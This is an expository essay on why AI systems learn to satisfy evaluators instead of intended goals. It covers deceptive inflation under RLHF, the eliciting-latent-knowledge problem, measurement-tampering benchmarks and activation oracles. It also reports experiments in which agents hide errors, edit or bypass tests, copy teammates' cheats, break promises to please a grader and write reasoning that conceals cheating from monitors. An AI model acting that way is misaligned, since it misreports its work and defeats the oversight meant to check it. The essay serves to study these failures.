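A proxy can be inaccurate because the people who supply it didn't see everything that happened. This often happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons. Someone comparing two pieces of an AI assistant's work rarely checks every file it changed and every command it ran. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what the system learns from such comparisons.

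In their model, the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief about the sequence of events s that produced it. The evaluator usually prefers the log with the higher apparent value:

apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is how good the events really were by the evaluator's own standards, and B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives them after seeing the log. Standard RLHF treats each comparison as if the evaluator had seen the events themselves. If there are enough comparisons and the same events always produce the same log, it selects the policy with the highest average apparent value, which may not have the highest average true value.

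### Hiding an error

In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running general calculations on a graphics card. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 to the user, and installing both is worth 11. If the drivers work but the CUDA installation fails, the result is worth −4. The assistant can also discard any error messages, which the user dislikes, so a hidden failure is worth −5.

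If the log mentions only the drivers, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. A user who thinks these are equally likely gives the log an apparent value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. That is better than the −4 for a log that shows an error. If the CUDA installation works half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
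|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The assistant should show its errors, but standard RLHF will teach it to hide them unless the user thinks a hidden failure has a probability above 5/6. In that case, a log without an error message looks worse to the user than a log with one.

A suspicious user causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. If the user is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping has an apparent value of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and showing any errors has a value of −2.5, both true and apparent, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Whenever the chance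 of success here is above zero but below one third, standard RLHF fails to learn the right policy at any level of suspicion, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying and hiding the errors produces it only when the installation fails.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with the truly best one. Overestimation is how much the apparent value exceeds the true value, and underestimation is how much it falls short. Both are averages over everything that might happen under the policy.

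- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has more overestimation than the best policy, and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has less underestimation than the best policy, but a lower true value.

The assistant that hides errors shows deceptive inflation, since the user overestimates its work by 1.5 on average. The one that attempts a hopeless installation shows overjustification. Informing people isn't always worthwhile. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

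They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and standard RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best over a best policy that doesn't look best, then the selected policy shows at least one of these failures. The reason is a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The selected policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

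Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. "Deceptive" refers to the false beliefs the policy produces and the higher ratings it gets from them. The failures also depend on the evaluator not knowing the policy. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would discount its silent logs by the right amount, so the average apparent value would equal the true value. Real evaluators don't have this knowledge. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead people who had limited time to check their answers.

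### Allowing for what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what evaluators believed, they could interpret the feedback correctly. They would treat a good rating for a silent log as approval of what the evaluator thought had happened.

Even so, the feedback may not determine what the user wants. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. Suppose a user values success at 11 in both cases and, on seeing this log, thinks the two are equally likely. A user who valued success at 1 when errors were kept and 21 when they were discarded would also expect 11, and would make the same choices in every comparison. A system that inferred the second set of values would hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and more comparisons of the same kind can't reduce it. In an example in their appendix,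 some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

Sometimes the system can infer the user's values even when the log is ambiguous. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows only errors, so a log without errors could mean either that NumPy is installed or that the assistant never tried to install it. The system can learn what each step is worth from the user's other choices and use this to calculate the value of stopping after Python. It can then use the user's rating of the log without errors to calculate the value of a successful NumPy installation that leaves no message in the log.

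Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated user. They trained one system in the standard way and gave another the user's exact beliefs.

| Task | User's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF learns to | With beliefs modelled, it learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% success | 90% hidden failure | Try anyway | Stop | Stop |
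| NumPy, 50% success | 90% installed | Stop without trying | Install with the default log | Install with the default log |
| NumPy, 50% success | 10% installed | Install with a long log the user doesn't want | Install with the default log | Install with the default log |

Modelling the user's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The theory predicted ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. The experiment confirms the calculations, but the method is far from practical because real developers don't know what each evaluator believes. However, a further theorem shows that where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

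Another obstacle is that people don't assign probabilities to complete sequences of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes instead that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the fish are healthy or the water is clear. The true value of an outcome is then the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, calculated from the features the evaluator believes are present.

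If every video that convinces the lake's owner that the fish are healthy also convinces them that the water is clear, the developers can learn from the owner's ratings only how much the owner values the two together. They could separate the two values by showing videos in which the owner believes one but not the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover all combinations of features that can really occur.

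They also show that developers don't need the evaluator's exact list of features. A more flexible model works if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model could, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, because a linear translation may connect these to human concepts. The paper is theoretical and does not test this suggestion.

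### Asking the system itself

Developers could ask the system what happened instead of modelling what the evaluator believes. An assistant that hid an error has usually processed the error message, so an honest answer would give the evaluator the missing information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem, usually called ELK, of training a system to answer honestly when its trainers can't check the answers.

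"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to the best-rated one. Some plans may be too complicated for people to follow. If one of them lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the AI probably has to represent the theft and the picture somewhere in its calculations.

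Developers could add a "reporter", a part that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They could train it on simple situations, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- **The direct translator** finds the AI's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words.
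- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and says that.

They differ only when a person would be fooled, and the trainers can't label those cases. If the trainers make any mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that favour the direct translator and then for situations in which each method would fail.

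| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Have people operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results themselves | A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts will see through human tricks but miss ones no human could understand |
| Penalise complicated reporters | If the AI's model is very large, translating from it may be more complicated than simulating a person |
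| Penalise slow reporters | Translating may also be slower, unless the training questions are hard enough to make simulating a person very slow |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the last steps of the prediction, where the video appears | Once a thief has tampered with the camera, it is clear that people will be fooled, even before it is clear whether the diamond will be stolen |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across similar situations | A reporter may learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

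"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents a penalty on slow reporters as more promising than its earlier proposals. It concludes that training would probably have to use information beyond the reporter's behaviour. The failures it describes are possible cases rather than predictions, because the report seeks a method that works however the AI thinks. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

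### Truthfulness and honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables that also include an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides. A variable is "latent" if whoever asks the question cannot observe it. The agent may observe it, or may only be better at inferring it.

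In the main example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can check its answers about temperature against the report. Sunshine affects the measurements but does not appear in the report, so the developers can't check answers about it, and the diagram of the example has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model and observations. An honest weather reporter who thinks there is a 70% chance it was sunny will say it was sunny, which is untruthful if the day was cloudy. A football referee who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is honest but not truthful.

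Developers usually can't see what a system believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. But if they know the right answers, they can reward truthfulness, and a system then maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it believes is most likely. Friedl and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that truthfulness and honesty coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has observations that determine the answer. Developers can therefore easily encourage honesty on questions they can answer, but have difficulty making it carry over to other questions.

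### What feedback cannot guarantee

Suppose the developers grade answers about sunshine by assuming that every warm day is sunny. The system has learned that 80% of warm, windy days are cloudy. When it is told that a day was warm and windy, its honest answer is "cloudy", but only "sunny" earns a reward.

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An agent is robustly capable if it does as well as possible by the training reward in every situation. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to consider right.

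Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the developers could see the sky but pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, "cloudy" would earn a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and "sunny" with probability 0.26, so the honest answer would still be rewarded more often.

The other main result concerns feedback that is perfect during training. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect and gets every one right. Developers train a system on these labels, then use it to check programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. A system that predicts whether the code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would think both get a perfect score in training, but they give different answers about the subtle flaws. The second would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched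 the intended one only during training.

Friedl and colleagues prove that any training method that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The paper's title claims more than its theorems prove. The result about perfect feedback rules out certainty that a method will produce an honest system, but it does not establish how likely an evaluation simulator is. A method that produced an honest system 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with the result.

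The result about learnable mistakes is stricter, but it applies only to agents that get the highest possible reward. An honest weather reporter would lose a little reward on warm, windy days, and real training might never remove that loss. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment by Collin Burns and co-authors, in which a strong language model learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some but not all of its teacher's errors. Training the strong model on the subject beforehand, without labels, made it better at recovering the truth. One explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and "give the right answer" may be simpler for a knowledgeable model than "give the right answer except where this teacher gets it wrong". Harris and colleagues expect this tendency to help less with systematic errors that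 are also simple, such as agreeing with the user.

A method that prefers simple systems may also fall outside the result about perfect feedback, which covers only indifferent methods. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, for all the developers know, it might produce either agent. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only if the developers have reason to think that the honest system is the simpler one, and Christiano and colleagues described cases where it wouldn't be.

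The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal representations, because they use more than behaviour. That doesn't mean these methods work.

The framework assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables, so it does not cover mismatched world models. The result about learnable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects only the agent's reward. In practice, people ask questions so they can act on the answers, and a system might gain or lose from what they do.

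### Testing for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into a test for language models. Each example in one of its four datasets is a short program that puts a diamond object in a vault, lets a "protector" and a "robber" run several commands, and then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond".

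In a fake positive, all three measurements suggest the diamond is there, but it isn't. For example, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. The training data includes 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. A detector has to distinguish fake positives from real ones without true labels for the untrusted programs.

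The trusted programs leave the same ambiguity as the engineer's labels. A detector trained on them might learn to predict either whether the diamond is there or whether the measurements will indicate that it is. Roger and colleagues found that a model trained on the true labels could easily detect the diamond. Without those labels, their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

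The researchers wrote the tampering commands themselves, so the test doesn't show how a system would tamper if it had learned to do so in training. Another dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. In some, the AI forges a bank's website instead of making the money.

Tampering can last longer when an agent improves its own harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that later versions inherit these changes, so a weakened test can stay in place while others accumulate. Its audit therefore examines changes to the harness, whereas earlier benchmarks tested whether an agent cheats on a given task.

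### Telling the system how good the evaluator is

Harris and colleagues tried a way for a system to learn from poor feedback without copying its faults. Each training example includes a label describing the evaluator. When people use the system, they give it a label describing a better evaluator than any in the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on political articles labelled by slant. When they then asked it to write for an "unbiased" evaluator, an AI grader judged 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels offset only part of the drop.

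In the other experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with the user earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The label stated the evaluator's suggestibility. When the label described a completely unsuggestible evaluator, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine runs failed to learn the pattern.

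This was an easy version of the problem. Whenever the reward for agreeing was less than 1, honesty already received a higher reward during training, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had partly seen. The researchers also knew every right answer, which they needed to calculate the rewards. On questions that nobody can check, a model might learn to imitate a stricter evaluator who still misses things.

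### Reading beliefs from the inside

Other researchers try to read what a model believes from its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which activations helped predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle adds a rescaled copy of the other model's activations to its own and then answers as usual. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a related tool, the natural language autoencoder. One part of it turns activations into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Researchers can score the reconstruction without a person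 judging whether the description is right, which avoids one source of human error. However, a description might help with reconstruction and still mislead its reader.

To test such methods, researchers need models that hide something the researchers already know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides a public set of models trained to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they know it. An auditor model then tries to discover the fact. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using censored models for the same purpose.

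Success on these tests would show that a method can find facts the researchers already know. But an activation oracle is also a trained reporter, so if people can check its answers only on easy questions, it may learn to give answers they would find plausible, just as the SmartVault's reporter might. Access to activations gives the oracle better evidence, but the developers still need a reason to think it will report that evidence on questions they can't check.

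Current oracles also have more basic faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* finds that further training on a particular kind of activation, meant to make an oracle a better specialist, can give it blind spots for specific concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that, inside some oracles, the directions representing stated confidence and correctness are almost unrelated, so a confident answer may be no more reliable than a hesitant one. As a partial remedy, it describes asking the oracle several times and keeping only the answers that agree often enough. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, explored such agreement as a measure of uncertainty, along with oracles that read several layers of a model at once. Agreement can filter out random errors, but it won't reveal a blind spot that affects every answer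 in the same way.

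## Cases in which AI systems pursued the measure and missed the target

A system that learned the intended target and one that learned to satisfy the measure behave alike when the target and the measure call for the same actions. Researchers can tell the systems apart only when those actions differ, and even then they have to work out why a system followed the measure. Suppose an AI model makes a failing software test pass without fixing the program. The task may have encouraged this shortcut, for example by offering no honest way to succeed. Training may have rewarded the trick, so that the model repeats it out of habit whenever a situation looks familiar. Or the model may have a goal about its grader, the person or program that scores its work, and do whatever it believes the grader will reward.

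These explanations make different predictions. Clearer instructions should stop a model that took a shortcut because its instructions invited it. A model acting from habit should keep using the trick for a while after it is no longer rewarded. A model with a goal about its grader should behave differently when its beliefs about the grader change, even if the task stays the same.

### A coin and a convincing answer

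In a well-known example of goal misgeneralisation from 2022, Langosco and co-authors trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned the reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

The reward was accurate, and the agent could see the coin but couldn't observe whether its designers cared about the coin or about the end of the level. The result doesn't show whether the agent had a goal of reaching the end or only a habit of running right, since either would take it past the coin. The agent was presumably too simple to have a concept of a grader to please.

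*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The standard remedy is to add training examples in which the target and the correlate differ, such as levels with the coin in other places.

That remedy requires someone who can recognise the target. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) describes a case where people often couldn't. The target was a correct answer to a question about a long passage, or a working program. The measure was approval from people who had only a few minutes to check. After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs.

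The theory of limited evaluators predicts this result. Training may have reinforced whatever style of argument won approval, so the models need not have had a goal about the people judging them.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

For most programming tasks, the target is a program that is correct on every input, and the measure is a set of tests. Researchers can make the two conflict by putting a mistake in one test. A correct program will then fail that test, so a program that passes it has almost certainly cheated.

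*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes an experiment with four frontier models and a simple sorting task. Its 24 scenarios varied the difficulty, the threats the agent faced, and whether the instructions prohibited cheating. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated, in some cases despite an explicit prohibition. They often acknowledged that they were being dishonest, so they evidently understood the rule. But combining an impossible task with threats encourages cheating about as strongly as an experiment can.

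*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports that the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. This is evidence against a rigid habit, but the models could still have a goal about the grader, because new wording can also change what a model believes about how its work will be scored.

A fairer test of a model's willingness to cheat would offer shortcuts alongside the intended work. If a model then took a shortcut when it could have done the work, the lack of an honest option couldn't be the reason. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks in which they could skip a verification step or infer the answer from information left nearby. Some tasks are chained together to imitate longer jobs.

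All these results depend on how researchers detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods on programming problems: running tests the agent hadn't seen, asking a language model to judge the code, and checking whether the agent had edited the test files. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the unseen tests added very little. Ambiguous cases remain difficult for any method, because a program whose narrow rule happens to fit the tests may be an honest mistake.

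### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents, the largest set of experiments with impossible tests. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench, where one visible test requires a wrong answer to pass. Vaid instructed every agent not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could therefore report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it.

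Agents in a team could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the record marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The table shows how often agents cheated in several of the experiments. All of them used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
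| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty record, without a sentence explaining acceptance | 6% |
| The task alone, plus a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

One sentence was enough to start the cheating. In teams that saw it, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

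Vaid considers two explanations for what happened next. Agents may have taken the label as permission, a sign of what the group tolerated. They may also have learned a method from the record, since every correct program failed and a teammate's cheat was the only working code they could see. Both probably played a part. Showing single agents a cheat with no label or author raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. This supports the method explanation, as does the fact that most agents copied a cheat marked "rejected". But reversing the acceptance reduced copying even though agents could still see the method, which only the permission explanation predicts.

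The models also differed in how often they cheated. When they could see one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

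Vaid then tested whether the cheating would continue on a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. No training took place between the problems, so most of the effect came from what was still in the conversation, not from a lasting change in the model.

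In the network experiments, each of 256 agents saw the work of six neighbours, without any labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so an example isn't always enough to make other agents cheat.

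Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one honest teammate warned them about the faulty test, and 2 after two such warnings. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

The evidence is somewhat less varied than readers might expect from the total of 20,111 agents. The total counts an agent once for every round it took part in, and 16,129 of those counted used gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

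These results are mainly evidence of invited shortcuts, because the same model with the same training cheated 7% of the time in one setting and 94% in another. They don't show why the word "accepted" was so effective. An agent may have wanted its own work to be accepted, which would be a goal about the grader. Or it may have inferred that the people running the team cared more about passing the tests than about the rule, and tried to give them what they wanted.

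### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two possibilities. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about this and comparing what the copies do.

Their first attempts changed only the model's beliefs about one party, and this didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, read that European law favoured a certain programming style. It concluded that the leadership must favour that style too, and adopted it. In the same way, a model that learns what a grader likes may infer that users like it as well. The final method therefore always sets two parties against each other:

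1. Choose two styles that are equally correct, such as single or double quotation marks around text in a program.
2. Have a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and training manuals, in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, and never show an AI acting on it, so that the model can't simply imitate an example.
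4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often each uses single quotes.

If R is the share of programs with single quotes, the result is

R(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, users prefer single)

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve such odd claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test.

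Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models that favoured the grader and the leadership. It was less reliable for the model trained to favour users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

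They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities. None had received safety training. The later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, because that should have strengthened every effect. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

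Another experiment used honesty instead of quotation marks. The target was for the model to keep its word, and the measure was whatever it believed the grader would reward. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't complete the task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

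| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior a lot, whereas a fixed habit of breaking promises would have persisted after either set of documents. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes stated the conflict and chose to follow the grader. In a second scenario, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the difference between the two sets of documents was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

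This is the best evidence here for a goal about the grader, but it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints that OpenAI never intended to release in that form. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. And the method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

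In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on another model, Olmo 3, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. This training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that such failures are hard to interpret. They had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model can mean that the model never adopted the beliefs.

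Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other developers' tests. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had contributed to both.

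### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

The same method can show whether training in one kind of cheating leads to a broader interest in the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks with tests as the only check, and both had learned to tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave them the documents about programming style, which didn't mention tampering. On short programming tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred way of building lists, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

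A model that had learned only how to tamper with tests would have no reason to adapt to a grader's preference for how lists are built. The result suggests that the training produced something broader than a habit of tampering, at least in gpt-oss-120b. Redwood's researchers had separately noticed that this model learned to seek reward faster than Kimi did and reasoned about it more openly.

Learning to cheat may affect a model's behaviour well outside programming. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, which uses 8,993 generated tasks, reports that models that learn to cheat where it does little harm also cheat where the stakes are high. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and co-authors (2025) in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. One proposed explanation is that the training strengthens a general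 rule-breaking character, which then affects everything the model does.

Good behaviour may spread in the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and fairness into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which covered reward hacking, deception, sycophancy and health. This fits the idea of a general character, but it also fits reward-seeking, because a model that learned that graders reward honesty would also do better on honesty tests.

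Training agents not to cheat can teach them to hide their cheating instead. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and co-authors (2025) in which a monitor detected cheating by reading the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but satisfied the new measure by writing reasoning that concealed the cheating.

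Another approach is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. Taking it is then no longer disobedient, so the model is less likely to learn that disobedience is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

### How training could favour a goal about the grader

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward never refers to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, but the researchers also gave each action a trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed stayed absent.

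The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, predicted these changes closely. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

Cov(reward, trait) ÷ average reward

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 40% of its attempts at a task. These attempts earn 0.7 on average, and the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.58, and the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048. If a round of training makes each attempt more common in proportion to its reward, reasoning about the grader will rise by 0.048 ÷ 0.58, or about 8 percentage points, to 48%. Nobody has to reward such reasoning or even know that it happens.

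Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It is meant to measure the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Developers could then act on the cause of an unwanted trait instead of waiting for it to appear and training against it.

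*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and a simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut, which starts with a weight of 0.01 in the model's choices. Reasoning about the grader starts with a weight of only 0.000001 but works in every environment. Each of the 100 rounds of training raises the weight of whatever works in that round's environment by 10%.

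In a single environment, the shortcut and reasoning about the grader grow equally fast, so the shortcut keeps 10,000 times as much weight. With 100 environments and one round in each, every shortcut grows by only 10%, to 0.011. Reasoning about the grader grows in all 100 rounds, by a factor of about 13,800, and ends at 0.0138, slightly above each shortcut.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same pattern. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. These calculations assume that reasoning about the grader works in every environment and that nothing pushes against it. Whether these assumptions hold in real training is an empirical question, and the o3 and Olmo results currently support different answers.

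Where such a goal is emerging, it may be only partly formed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system trying to perform well in training and testing. On that view, one model can have some habits, take some invited shortcuts, and reason about its grader only on certain kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation rather than as a trait a model either has or lacks.

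### What a low cheating rate leaves open

Some of the newest models cheat very little in tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives each agent a score, which is the share of runs in which it cheated while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The target is to do the task as the user meant it. The table shows the results for four models from November 2026.

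| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
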